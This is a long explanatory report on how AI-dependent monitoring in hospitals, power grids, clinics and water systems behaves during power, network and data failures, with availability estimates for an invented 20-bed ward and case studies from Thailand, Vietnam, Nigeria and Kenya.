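# How AI monitoring and control systems should behave when power, networks or data fail

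## AI monitoring systems and the ways they partly fail

Hospitals, electricity companies and vehicle operators use artificial intelligence (AI) to watch for danger and, increasingly, to act on it. *AI-dependent oversight* means any monitoring or control of people, machines or processes that relies on an AI system's output. The AI system itself relies on electricity, network connections and data. Any of these can fail completely or partly. For example, one sensor out of twenty may stop sending data, a two-way network link may carry traffic in only one direction, or a tripped breaker may cut power to half a server room.

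Patient monitoring is the most familiar case. On general hospital wards, nurses take vital signs (pulse, breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure) every four to eight hours. Research cited in *Reliability of an all-in-one wearable sensor for continuous vital signs monitoring* found that checks this far apart miss more than 80% of episodes of low oxygen and low blood pressure. Wearable sensors measure every minute or so, and software turns the readings into alerts or a risk score.

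Operators in grid control rooms watch and steer the high-voltage network, and AI tools now help them sort alarms. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), from the US power industry's research institute, presents an early tool that lets an operator type a question in plain English and uses a language model to explain the matching alarms. The tool can run on a laptop with no internet connection or in a private cloud, and which outages will stop it depends on where it runs. Choi's *Control Room of the Future* presents a national laboratory's alarm tool that runs on local computers.

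Driverless fleets rely most heavily on AI, because it controls the cars as well as monitoring their surroundings. Software detects pedestrians and applies the brakes, with no driver to take over and at most a remote operator connected by a mobile network. The cars also depend on the city's infrastructure, and a blackout in San Francisco left robotaxis stopped in the streets.

### An invented ward

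Many of the calculations use an imaginary hospital ward with 20 beds. Each patient wears a sensor that sends pulse, breathing rate and blood oxygen once a minute to a gateway, a small computer on the ward. With every bed occupied, the sensors send 1,200 sets of readings an hour, or 28,800 a day. The gateway forwards them over a mobile phone link to a model in the cloud, which scores each patient's risk of getting seriously worse. Scores and alerts appear on a nurse's tablet.

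The components of AI monitoring systems already exist. *Data availability and usability of a remote device for vital sign monitoring* (Jonkers, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Dutch university hospital has monitored 120 ward beds with wearables since 2017. *A novel digital health approach to improving global pediatric sepsis care* describes how, in Bangladesh, researchers combined hospital wearables with machine learning and sent nearly all the data over 3G and 4G.

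### The chain from sensor to action

Seven links connect a patient's falling oxygen to a nurse at the bedside: the sensor, the power, the network, the data pipeline, the model, the alert, and the person or machine that acts. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) instead lists eleven layers and stresses that faults spread from one to the next. The person at the end of the chain usually sees only the last screen, so it helps to know how earlier faults appear on it.

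Sensors can fail intermittently and lose some measurements more often than others. Jonkers and colleagues tested a new upper-arm sensor on 45 patients. While worn in hospital, it delivered a pulse reading in 87% of minutes, a breathing rate in 56% and a blood oxygen reading in 48%. Most gaps lasted a minute, but each patient's longest gap averaged 36 minutes for pulse and 98 for oxygen. If the invented ward used that sensor, about ten of its 20 patients would lack a current oxygen reading at any given moment. For those patients, the nurse would see either a dash in the oxygen column or the last value received, depending on the software.

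Camera faults are harder to detect because a camera with a dirty lens still produces a picture. *Knowledge-Guided Floodwater Level Reasoning for Cloud-Edge Collaborative Monitoring* (2026) describes a flood monitor in which a small computer on site grades each image and sends the uncertain ones to the cloud. Images from a dirty lens are also uncertain, so the system handles these useless images as difficult ones and uses cloud computing on them without getting a meaningful result. In *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a simulated driving system had perception failures in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios, with no internal sign of a fault. One cause was a low sun that blinded the camera for about a second and a half. A separate monitor detected 29 of the 31 failures.

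Power problems often look like something else to the operator. NERC's *Loss of Monitoring or Control Capability due to Power Supply Failure* (2019), from the body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, describes a case that began with a tripped breaker. Batteries carried the load for two hours and ran out. The servers then lost power because nobody had wired their second supply to the alternate source. Operators in the control room saw little sign of trouble, as the analysis software kept producing results from old readings for 90 minutes. An alarm had gone to the building staff, who thought it was false and did not pass it on. At another site, staff expected eight hours of power from a battery system that could supply only two.

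Network faults tend to interrupt all data at once, which makes them recognisable. Among patients sent home on the day of weight-loss surgery, 49% of heart-rate measurements never arrived, according to *The value of Continuous Remote Monitoring in Clinical Decision Making*. In 38.1% of all measurements, every value was missing, including activity and posture, which suggests a fault in the connection rather than the sensor. But a connection can also fail partially. *NERC Lessons Learned* (2025), a digest of incidents from the grid operator PJM, describes a line between control centres that deteriorated until it carried traffic in only one direction. The servers appeared healthy but transmitted nothing.

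Data can also arrive late. The wearables in Bangladesh could store up to 18 hours of readings when the connection was poor, so the researchers lost no data during brief interruptions. The delay doesn't harm a research record, but a nurse who needs the 3:00 reading at 3:00 and gets it at 3:40 has *stale data*, which is data too old to describe the current state of what is being monitored.

The data pipeline is the software that collects readings, timestamps them and combines them for the model. A wrong clock can break it. Dajewski (2025), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, traces one loss of grid monitoring and control to the replacement of a failed GPS clock, with the network's time service set up incorrectly. Missing data is harder to notice than a clock fault. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) simulated 200 requests to a data service that gradually got worse. By the second of four stages,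 22% of the responses were incomplete while accuracy was 0.86. Accuracy fell by only 0.03 over all four stages, so monitoring it alone would have revealed almost none of the decline.

Given poor input, a model will usually still return an answer. The same paper simulated a chain of five processing steps with a weak first step, whose confidence works out at about 0.31. The four later steps averaged 0.875, which raised the confidence of the whole chain to 0.76, but only 41% of its results were correct. On the invented ward, a fault like this would look like an ordinary risk score. Checking that data are fresh and machines are running does not help much, because both may be fine. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that picks up the wrong cup without setting off a system-health alarm. It can also be difficult to work out afterwards what went wrong. An expert quoted in *Utilities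 turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that few electricity companies could retrace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons.

The monitoring result also has to reach someone. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes two ways this can fail while the model works properly: nobody configured an alert for that kind of failure, or the alert went to the wrong team or to no team. NERC's collection includes a third, in which a blown fuse cut the link to a substation and a text message appeared silently on the operator's screen. For three hours, nobody noticed that the control room could no longer operate the equipment there. Too many alerts can have much the same effect as none. *From perception to response* (Dong and Yang, 2026), a review of 32 studies of hospital wearables, covers a ward study in which 878 of 972 alerts concerned the technology and only 94 concerned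 a patient. Reviewers confirmed 33 of the patient alerts, which is roughly one in thirty of all the alerts.

The last step in patient monitoring is responding to the alert, and if that step fails, nobody comes to the patient. Dong and Yang cite a trial in which 28% of the monitored cases had no documented nurse response to an alert. Some of those nurses may have responded without writing it down, so we can't tell from the records how many alerts went unanswered. When a machine responds instead of a person, it may take the wrong action. Control Global's *When digital communications became safety critical* draws on a July 2026 inspection report about a US nuclear plant, where a badly configured network switch flooded the control network with traffic. Operators' screens slowed or froze, and the valves feeding steam to the turbine shut while the plant was at full power.

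### Outages, degraded modes and silence

In a total outage, a system stops working, while in *degraded mode* it keeps running with some part missing or impaired, so it does less or works less well. The Texas grid operator's control-room software once failed completely for 24 minutes and then ran in a "degraded" state for another 78, according to TCAP's *ERCOT operator error causes chaotic system crash*.

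*Intermittent operation* is repeated switching between working and not working, as on a site with daily power cuts. It is harder on equipment and staff than you would expect from the total hours lost, because each restart can fail. NERC describes a control room where the backup generator started as intended, but all the devices powered up together and the surge of current tripped the breakers. The links to other control centres went down after the power had come back.

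These failures also differ in whether anyone notices them. A loud failure produces an alarm, an error message or a blank screen. *Silent degradation* is loss of function or accuracy without any warning. The same fault can cause either. In Lin and Zhang's example, a memory error in a processor may crash the machine, or it may alter the model's stored numbers and cause systematic mistakes without a crash. Whether a failure counts as loud also depends on whether someone notices the warning. The soundless pop-up was technically a warning, but nobody noticed it for three hours.

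### Why a partial failure can be worse

Nurses go back to checking patients at the bedside when a tablet stops working, but they have no reason to do so when it still shows 20 risk scores, even if six of those scores were computed from hour-old readings.

Suppose that nurses on the invented ward made rounds every four hours before the system arrived, and that the hospital then extended the interval to eight. If the system fails and the nurses notice, they return to four-hourly rounds and the patients are about as safe as they used to be. If the readings from six beds freeze and nobody notices, those six patients may go eight hours without a nurse checking them while their scores still look reassuring, which leaves them worse off than if there had been no system.

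The argument depends on nurses making rounds less often. In most of the comparative studies in Dong and Yang's review, ordinary observations continued alongside the wearables. On such a ward, a silent failure removes only the extra protection, which is a good reason to keep the rounds. However, nurses in those studies also valued the time that monitoring might save, and cutting rounds is an obvious way to save it.

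Partial failures can also keep a backup from starting, because backup equipment typically takes over only when the main equipment has failed completely. Hatch (2023), in *NERC Lessons Learned*, describes a "half failed" network switch whose attached firewalls stayed in service when they should have handed over to the backup firewalls. Operators noticed frozen screens and had no working monitoring for more than 30 minutes, until staff moved the system to a backup control centre. The recommended fixes included a health check that tests beyond the nearest device.

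Degraded operation is not bad in itself. Grid operators use a program called a state estimator, which calculates the condition of the whole network from whatever measurements arrive. The *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance* from Texas RE, the regional reliability body, reports that about 96% of measurements were available overall, and 92.4% at the points most critical to the estimator. The program still reached a solution more than 99.98% of the time. This is good engineering, because a system with spare measurements should keep working when it loses a few. But it also means that getting a solution is weak evidence that the input data was good, so operators need a separate indication of data quality.

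### Terms for what should happen

Engineers have a vocabulary for deciding in advance what a failing system will do. The ward examples below belong to the invented ward.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe state | The condition a system should enter when it cannot do its job, chosen because it does least harm | The tablet removes the old scores and shows "start manual rounds" |
| Fail-safe | Built so that a failure leads to the safe state | The scores disappear by themselves when readings stop arriving |
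| Fail-open | When the monitor fails, the activity it checks continues unchecked | The mobile link drops and care on the ward goes on without risk scores |
| Fail-closed | When the monitor fails, the activity it checks is stopped | A driverless car halts when the monitor on its cameras fails |
| Fail-operational | Built to keep performing its essential function after a failure, because stopping would be dangerous | A second computer keeps steering the car until it is off the motorway |
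| Fallback | The simpler method, automatic or human, that takes over when the main system cannot be used | Nurses measure vital signs by hand and chart them on paper |
| Heartbeat | A regular signal whose absence shows that a component has stopped | The gateway sends a short message to the tablet every minute |
| Proof test | A deliberate check that a safety function still works from end to end | A technician feeds in a dangerously low oxygen reading and waits for the tablet to sound |

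Stopping is not always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that an immediate halt can be hazardous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. A hospital ward has no fail-closed option, because patients are still ill while the monitor is down.

A fallback can be as simple as a preset decision. In the Oralytics study, a trial of a dental-health app, the software used one whenever the AI could not retrieve the data it needed. Participants still received a decision, but it was not personalised (*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, 2025).

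Common-cause failure and deskilling both undermine fallbacks. In a *common-cause failure*, a single event disables several parts at once, including parts meant to back each other up. NERC records a control centre where one electrical fault disabled both a firewall switch and its spare, because both drew power through the same power-transfer unit in the same rack. *Deskilling* is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after relying on automation for it. It matters most where the fallback is manual, such as a nurse using a paper chart.

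Building or approving such a system starts with estimating how often each link will be off, then preparing the site and choosing what the system does when it cannot work properly. The next steps are detecting silent failures (a cardiac monitoring recall is one example), handling bad data, and building fallbacks, including handing over to people and keeping their skills up. Testing and the legal requirements follow, and then the question of how much of this the evidence supports.

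## Estimating how often the system will be off, and when

*Availability* is the share of time for which something works. A cloud company may promise 99.5% for its model, but a nurse on the hypothetical ward gets a risk score only when the power, the mobile link, the model and the patient's sensor are all working at once. The whole system therefore has a lower availability than any of its parts, and multiplying the parts' availabilities together gives a fair estimate of it. The timing of outages is harder to estimate, but it matters because two systems with the same availability can miss very different numbers of emergencies, depending on when they fail.

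### Listing the dependencies

A hospital can find what the system depends on by working backwards from the alert on the tablet and asking at each step what else has to work. The tablet needs a charged battery, a connection and a user who can sign in. The risk score needs the cloud model, which in turn needs the cloud company's databases, sign-in service and electricity. The hospital can leave out any event that would empty the ward anyway, such as a fire.

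People tend to forget small dependencies. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) describes grid operators who sat in one control centre and ran computers in another, and who lost both monitoring and control when the link between the two failed. One of the causes was an expired software licence. Other organisations' data can be a dependency too. NERC counted ten losses of grid-analysis software in 2024, up from six in 2023. The main reason was that companies had extended their models to cover neighbouring networks and so relied on the neighbours to report changes. Heat can also cause failures. Gudipaty, Hanafy and colleagues, in *Practical Considerations for Failure Resilient ML Systems at the Edge*, point out that small computers outside data centres often lack cooling, and slow down or switch themselves off when they get too hot. The same can happen to a gateway in a ward cupboard.

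For each item, write down how much of the time it is off, how long a typical outage lasts, which patients it affects and what else uses the same supply, company or building. For the invented ward, a shortened list looks like this:

| Dependency | Availability | Time off per day | Who loses monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway power | 97% | 43 minutes | All 20 patients |
| Mobile link | 95% | 72 minutes | All 20 patients |
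| Cloud model | 99.5% | 7 minutes | All 20 patients |
| Usable sensor data | 96% | 58 minutes | One patient at a time |

### From the list to hours without monitoring

When a system needs every one of its parts, engineers say that the parts are in series. If the parts fail independently of each other, the availability of the whole is the product of the availabilities of the parts:

A = 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.995 × 0.96 = 0.88

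The system is off for the other 12% of the time, or 2.9 hours a day (about 1,050 hours a year). As a check, the times in the table add up to 3.0 hours. This sum is slightly too high because it double-counts any minute when two parts are off.

The 88% is the chance that a particular patient has a current score at a randomly chosen moment. The other 12% combines two kinds of outage. The three shared parts are all working 91.7% of the time, so for 2.0 hours a day no patient on the ward has a score. The remaining 0.9 hours are gaps that affect individual patients at different times. A nurse can easily check one patient by hand, but checking all 20 may need extra staff.

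The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as "usable". The 96% figure holds only if a gap of a few minutes does no harm. The upper-arm sensor that Jonkers and colleagues tested delivered an oxygen reading in only 48% of minutes. If the ward required a fresh oxygen reading every minute, that sensor would reduce availability to 44%. So the buyer needs to define "usable" before calculating availability, for example as "a score calculated from readings less than ten minutes old".

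The multiplication also shows where to spend money. A cloud contract with 99.99% availability instead of 99.5% would give the ward about 6 more minutes of monitoring a day, while raising the mobile link's availability from 95% to 99% would add 53 minutes.

Real parts don't fail independently. A power cut in the district may stop the gateway and the phone mast together. In a series system, this overlap makes total availability slightly higher than the formula predicts. The ward's availability must lie between 87.5% (no two parts are ever off together) and 95% (every other outage falls inside those of the mobile link). The formula is therefore good enough for estimating the total hours off, but much less reliable for estimating how many emergencies the system will miss.

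### When the outage and the emergency share a cause

Suppose that storms affect the invented ward for 5% of the year, or about 440 hours. During storms, injured people arrive and the power and phone mast fail. 20% of the ward's emergencies happen in those hours, but the system works for only 40% of that time. It works 90.5% of the rest of the year.

| | Storm hours | Other hours | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
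| Share of time | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| System working | 40% | 90.5% | 88% |
| Emergencies, out of 100 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Emergencies with no monitoring | 12 | 7.6 | 19.6 |

Availability over the year is still 88% (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.905). If outages occurred at random, 12 in 100 emergencies would happen while the system was off. In this example about 20 do, 12 of them during the stormy 5% of the year. A supplier could truthfully quote 88% availability, but a buyer would be wrong to take that to mean the system will catch 88% of emergencies.

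Most buyers won't know how well a system works in storms, but they can work out the worst case. If the system works 88% of the time over the year but fails completely in every storm hour, it misses 26 emergencies in 100. If storms make no difference, it misses 12. It could miss fewer than 12 if most of the downtime is planned maintenance at quiet times. A buyer should therefore ask the supplier for the dates and times of past outages as well as the yearly percentage.

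Some evidence links power cuts to emergencies. *Reliable electricity to advance quality health care in low-resource settings* (Vinci, Kwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 study in Ghana that estimated a 43% rise in the risk of dying in a health facility for each day on which the power was out for more than two hours. This is an association, and facilities with poor power may have other problems that also cause deaths. But a power cut stops oxygen machines as well as monitors, so it could easily cause the emergencies that the monitors are meant to detect.

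Any service that fails under load will tend to fail when most people need it, so heavy use can have the same effect as a storm. On 12 November 2026 a dormant software defect disabled servers that handle Microsoft's email. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect took effect when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from another service had moved onto the same servers, and use in North America was at its daily peak.

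### Backups that fail together

The usual remedy for an unreliable part is to add a second one. If the invented ward adds a second mobile link that is also up 95% of the time, and the two fail independently, both are down only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The ward's downtime falls from 2.9 hours a day to 1.8.

Now suppose the two carriers rent space on the same mast, and power cuts at the mast account for three of the five percentage points of downtime. Both links then fail together at least 3% of the time. The pair is up about 97% of the time instead of 99.75%, and the ward is still off for 2.4 hours a day. This common-cause failure removes more than half of the benefit the ward paid for. A battery on the gateway wouldn't help, since the mast would still have no power.

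In the October 2025 outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, three backups failed together because they shared one set of instructions. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that DynamoDB, a database service, needed current entries in DNS, the internet's address book. One program wrote plans for those entries, and three copies of a second program, each in a separate group of data centres, carried out the plans. One copy fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, a newer one was in place, and it overwrote that one. Another copy was clearing away old plans at that moment and deleted the plan that had just gone into use. This left the database's address blank, and none of the three copies could repair it, so engineers had to do it by hand.

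Amazon restored the address in under three hours, but the disruption lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes because other services had built up backlogs or lost track of their servers. An estimate based only on the time to fix the original fault would have been far too short.

A backup in another cloud region can still depend on the first region. During the same outage, customers worldwide who used one common type of login could not run queries on Redshift, Amazon's data-analysis service, because a defect made Redshift check those logins in Virginia. The tool that should report an outage may also run in the region that fails. IsDown's *Outage in Amazon AI* (2025), a copy of Amazon's notice, lists CloudWatch, which customers use to monitor their own systems, among the affected services. A hospital that relied on CloudWatch to watch a model in Virginia could have lost the model and the warning at the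 same time.

Physical causes of outages can be just as hard to avoid. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes drone strikes in March that damaged several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. A nearby hospital whose monitoring ran in those buildings could have lost it just as casualties arrived, a worse version of the problem with storms. In October a cable fault cut the mains supply to one of Google's three London zones. The control logic for the power equipment was misconfigured, and services failed for about six hours for customers including hospitals.

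Sometimes a backup works but runs slowly because it shares a server with another program. Gudipaty and colleagues ran two image-recognition programs on separate small servers, each with a spare copy on the other's server. When one program switched to its spare, its response time rose by 17.2% and the other program's rose by 9.8%. They also note that the controller that detects failures and switches to the spare is often a single machine with no backup.

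A team can find shared causes on paper by listing the name of the electricity supply, carrier, building, cloud region, sign-in service and licence that each main part and its backup use. Any name on both lists is a shared cause, and the backup gives no protection when that shared service or site fails. The carrier entry should include the owner of the mast or cable, because two phone companies may use the same one.

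### Measured outages

The ward's percentages are invented, so a buyer needs real ones. Health facilities in poorer countries have the largest power problem. Vinci and colleagues, a team led by the World Health Organization (WHO), give the current joint estimate by the WHO and the World Bank. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, facilities with unreliable electricity serve about 478 million people and facilities with none serve about 433 million. Only half of the hospitals in sub-Saharan Africa have a reliable supply. *World Health Day 2026* (2026), from the international energy-access organisation SEforALL, reports that 100,000 health facilities in that region lack adequate power.

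These totals show how common the problem is, but they don't help you fill in a row of the table. For that you need sensors on site, and Vinci and colleagues report results from three countries:

| | Nigeria | DR Congo | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities measured | 93 | 25 | 210 |
| Length of study | 18 months | 29 months | 18 months |
| Average interruptions per day | 2.05 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Median length of an interruption | 6.0 minutes | 13.1 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
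| Voltage within 10% of nominal | 27.0% | 73.9% | 87.0% |

Multiplying the number of interruptions by their median length underestimates the total time without power. For the Democratic Republic of the Congo, this method gives about 9 minutes a day, but the quarter of interruptions that lasted 81 minutes or more add up to at least 14 minutes a day on their own. Power can also be on but at an unsuitable voltage. In the Nigerian facilities, equipment that tolerates only a 10% voltage deviation would have had suitable power for about a quarter of the time, even though the supply was on for far more of it.

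Control-room systems on the North American grid are rarely off. NERC recorded 42 failures of control-room software in 2024, up from 33 in 2023, and in 27 of them operators completely lost monitoring or control. None of the 42 cut off any customers. Over 2020–2024 the average outage lasted 77 minutes, and NERC calculates availability at 99.992%, or about 42 minutes of downtime a year for each system. Software faults were the most common cause. Outside communications companies accounted for only 13 of 231 events, but control rooms have their own staff and private links, so these figures are a poor guide to outages on a ward with one mobile link.

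Cloud services usually fail less often than either the power or the mobile link, but a single failure can last a long time. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the Microsoft outage of November 2026 lasted almost 24 hours and affected users in 74 countries and territories. Safeguards that should have confined the problem to one region failed. The outage disrupted Microsoft's security-monitoring product, Defender, along with email and the Copilot AI assistant. *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that it also blocked chlorine warnings at a German theme park hotel, where 15 guests were injured. Most customers lost a day of work, but at the hotel the email service had become part of a safety system, perhaps without anyone having listed it as a dependency.

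The Amazon outage of 2025 also stopped other kinds of monitoring. Home security cameras made by Ring, an Amazon company, were out of order for more than 12 hours, according to Pingoru's *Ring incident* (2025), a copy of Ring's status page. Digital Health News' *AWS outage causes disruption to patient care across NHS sites* (2025) quotes a hospital technology chief as saying that at least ten sites in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had lost their Oracle systems. Hospitals went back to paper records.

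One 24-hour outage a year gives an availability of 99.7%, which is better than the 99.5% in the ward's table. An availability of 99.5% could mean 7 minutes of downtime every day, which nurses would hardly notice, or 44 hours in one stretch each year, which would need a staffing plan. The list of dependencies therefore has to include the length of a typical outage as well as the total downtime.

### What the outage records leave out

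Most published records miss short interruptions. NERC's count of 231 events includes only those that lasted more than 30 minutes. A control room that lost its screens for 20 minutes every week would not be counted, even though it would be without them for 17 hours a year. Surveys of health facilities can be even cruder. Vinci and colleagues mention a standard question in which staff are asked whether the power went off for more than two hours on any day of the past week. A facility with the typical Kenyan pattern, a little over one interruption a day of about a minute each, would count as perfectly reliable.

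Short interruptions stop monitoring for longer than the power is off. If the gateway takes five minutes to restart, that Kenyan pattern stops monitoring for about 8 minutes a day, although the power is off for less than 2. A small battery would prevent nearly all of this, but a buyer who had seen only the survey answer would have no reason to install one.

Large incident counts can mislead in the other direction. Robinson (2026), in *Digital Disruption*, reports 274,620 IT incidents in 2025 at NHS England and five large hospital trusts, and the headline calls them outages. That would be about 750 outages a day across six organisations. Many were probably minor faults, and the trusts don't record incidents in the same way. The figures come from freedom-of-information requests by Dynatrace, which sells IT monitoring software. They can't be used to calculate availability without data on how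 long the incidents lasted.

Start times are also uncertain. Ring's log begins more than three hours after Amazon's database failed. The cameras may have kept working until then, or Ring may have been slow to post a notice. All records of this kind omit failures in which a system stays on but produces meaningless output without warning.

None of these sources separates storm hours from calm ones, so a hospital has to collect for itself the figure that changed the result from 12 missed emergencies to 20. Cheap sensors can record each loss of power, and the gateway can record each loss of the mobile link and the age of the latest reading. Both need batteries to keep recording when the power fails. Recording should continue through at least one storm season, because a month of dry-season logs would contain almost no storm hours. Staff can then compare the times of the outages with those of the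 ward's emergency calls.

A year of local records will probably still contain no day-long cloud failure, so the buyer has to add those from public incidents. One 24-hour outage every three years, for example, adds 8 hours to the yearly total. That hardly changes the ward's 1,050 hours, but it means the ward needs enough staff and paper charts to get through a whole day without the system.

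## Preparing a site where power and connections are unreliable

Once a hospital knows how often its power and mobile link fail, it can prepare by adding a battery, moving the model onto a computer in the building, storing readings until the link returns, or keeping a spare gateway on site. AI systems have already run in clinics and villages with poor power or connections, and these deployments help to show which measures are worth paying for. However, most of the published studies measured accuracy or patients' health rather than hours lost to outages.

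### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and lead to blindness if the damage isn't caught in time. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists when Google tested a model that detects this damage in photographs of the eye. The model was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes.

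For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the system. Before the clinics had it, nurses emailed a specialist the photographs that looked normal, in batches covering several weeks, and the results usually came back one to two weeks later. Some nurses sent abnormal-looking photographs by instant message, but an answer still usually took days.

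The model gave no result for more than a fifth of the images. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for Thailand. The designers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a quality threshold, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone without a car or paid time off. Nurses sometimes wasted time retaking or editing photographs to get them accepted.

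Slow connections were a separate problem because the clinics had to upload every photograph to the cloud. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only 10 in the first two hours.

Google's team changed the rules of the study so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected photograph alongside the patient's records before anyone referred the patient (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared some patients a needless journey but did not speed up uploads.

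A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020 and found an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening disease. Specialists checked every image as a precaution. The performance measures all concerned accuracy, so a slow connection could halve the number of patients a clinic saw without affecting them.

### Chest X-rays on battery power

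Software can also read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, typically giving each image a score, for example from 0 to 1. *Scanned* (Min, Halton and colleagues, 2025) reports that the WHO has endorsed this for screening people aged 15 and over. Portable X-ray machines allow screening far from a hospital while their batteries last.

*Early Evaluation of an Ultra-Portable X-ray System for Tuberculosis Active Case Finding* (Vo, Codlin and colleagues, 2021) tested a 3.5 kg battery-powered machine at a hospital in Hanoi, then in a mountain district and on an island. The manual listed 100 images per charge, but the team got 42. Three radiologists rated the portable machine's images a little lower than those from the hospital's fixed machine (3.71 against 3.99 out of 5), but the AI software's average score was 0.37 for both. The equal averages suggest that slightly poorer images didn't greatly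 affect the software, but they don't prove that it scored each patient the same way.

The campaign screened 4,394 people, 790 of them with the battery-powered machine. By day, staff used it alongside a mains-powered machine. In the evening, if it had enough charge left, they took it to the homes of people who had not come. At 42 images per charge, 790 people need at least 19 charges, but a planner who relied on the manual would have allowed for eight. Radiologists on site decided who should give a sputum sample, and a senior radiologist in Hanoi checked the abnormal images within 24 hours. Screening therefore depended on a charged battery but not on the AI software.

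Health workers in northeast Nigeria used similar equipment in rural areas without electricity. *Comparing tuberculosis symptom screening to chest X-ray with artificial intelligence* reports that testing only people with an AI score of at least 0.5 found almost as many cases as testing everyone with any symptom, with less than half as many tests. This is good evidence that the method works off the grid, but planners also need to know how much screening time they would lose to flat batteries, and these results cover only accuracy and the number of tests.

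### A cloud model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 24-hour clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship, see most patients. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied Penda's AI Consult tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A language model checks the clinician's notes during the visit and returns a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which supplied the model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

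Penda also keeps its patient records in the cloud, so a clinic that loses its connection loses access to them as well as to the AI. The problem the team describes, however, was slow responses. Testing before the launch missed the delays, and Penda's staff found them only when they sat with clinicians at every clinic. An outage log would not have shown them because the system stayed on throughout. Answers were late partly because so many clinicians were now calling the model at once. By the time a late answer arrived, the clinician had often told the patient what would happen next and found it awkward to go back on it. Engineers rewrote the code and brought the average response time to under three seconds.

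During the first month, the tool reduced treatment errors by 4%, a difference so small it could have been chance. The reduction later reached 13%, but Penda had started coaching its clinicians by then, so the improvement can't be attributed to faster answers alone.

In the same month, an infant who came in with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died. The software had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Red alerts did not appear reliably on clinicians' screens at that time, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. Preparing a site therefore has to include checking that alerts appear on the computers the staff use.

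*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, but the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. The model cost about four US cents per patient.

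Neither Kenyan paper reports how many hours the tool was unavailable. The trial counted all the patients of a clinician with access as having had AI help, so any hours without a connection would have made the tool look less effective than it is when it works. The trial took place in one private network of urban clinics, so the result may not apply to a rural clinic with worse power. PATH's *Global Learning Agenda on Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), which draws on more than 60 institutions in Africa, Asia and Latin America, lists reliable infrastructure as one of its six priorities for tools like this one.

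### Water pumps and silent sensors

Between 10% and 67% of improved water sources in rural sub-Saharan Africa are out of order at any given time, according to an estimate cited in *Ensemble machine learning and forecasting can achieve 99% uptime for rural handpumps*, and many of them will never be repaired. A sensor on each pump could show a water authority where to send a mechanic. But if the sensor sends a message only when somebody pumps, silence can mean that the pump is broken, the sensor's battery is flat or there is no phone signal. A mechanic who brings only pump parts can't fix the last two problems.

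The cheapest time to solve this is before installation, by having the sensor send a short daily message with its battery voltage and signal strength even when nobody has pumped. A water authority could then make a reasonable guess from its office:

| What the authority receives | Sensors nearby | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling battery voltage, then silence | Working | Flat battery | Send someone with a battery |
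| Normal messages, then silence | Also silent | Phone network fault | Wait, and call the phone company |
| Daily messages, but no pumping | Working | Broken pump, or people using another source | Phone the village, then send a mechanic |
| Normal messages, then silence | Working | Damaged or stolen sensor | Phone the village, then send a technician |

*Evaluation of Long-Term Performance of Six PM2.5 Sensor Types*, a study of outdoor air-pollution monitors, found loose power connections, battery faults, damaged memory cards and lost communications. It recommends separate indicators for power, battery voltage, data storage and communications on both the device and the online dashboard.

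A sensor can stay connected and still send useless data. *A Low-Cost Smart Sensor Network for Catchment Monitoring* describes a test of water-level sensors on rivers in which only 0.275% of readings failed to arrive, mainly because of the mobile network. But one sensor kept sending completely random values, and staff who visited the site found that spiders had been climbing into its tube.

People can monitor water points instead of sensors. During the Ethiopian drought of 2015–16, survey workers spent about 16 weeks travelling constantly between water points and reporting by phone. *Comparative performance of rural water supplies during drought* says the reports sped up the response, but that monitoring on this scale is unlikely to be practical or affordable in normal times.

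### Running the model on site or in the cloud

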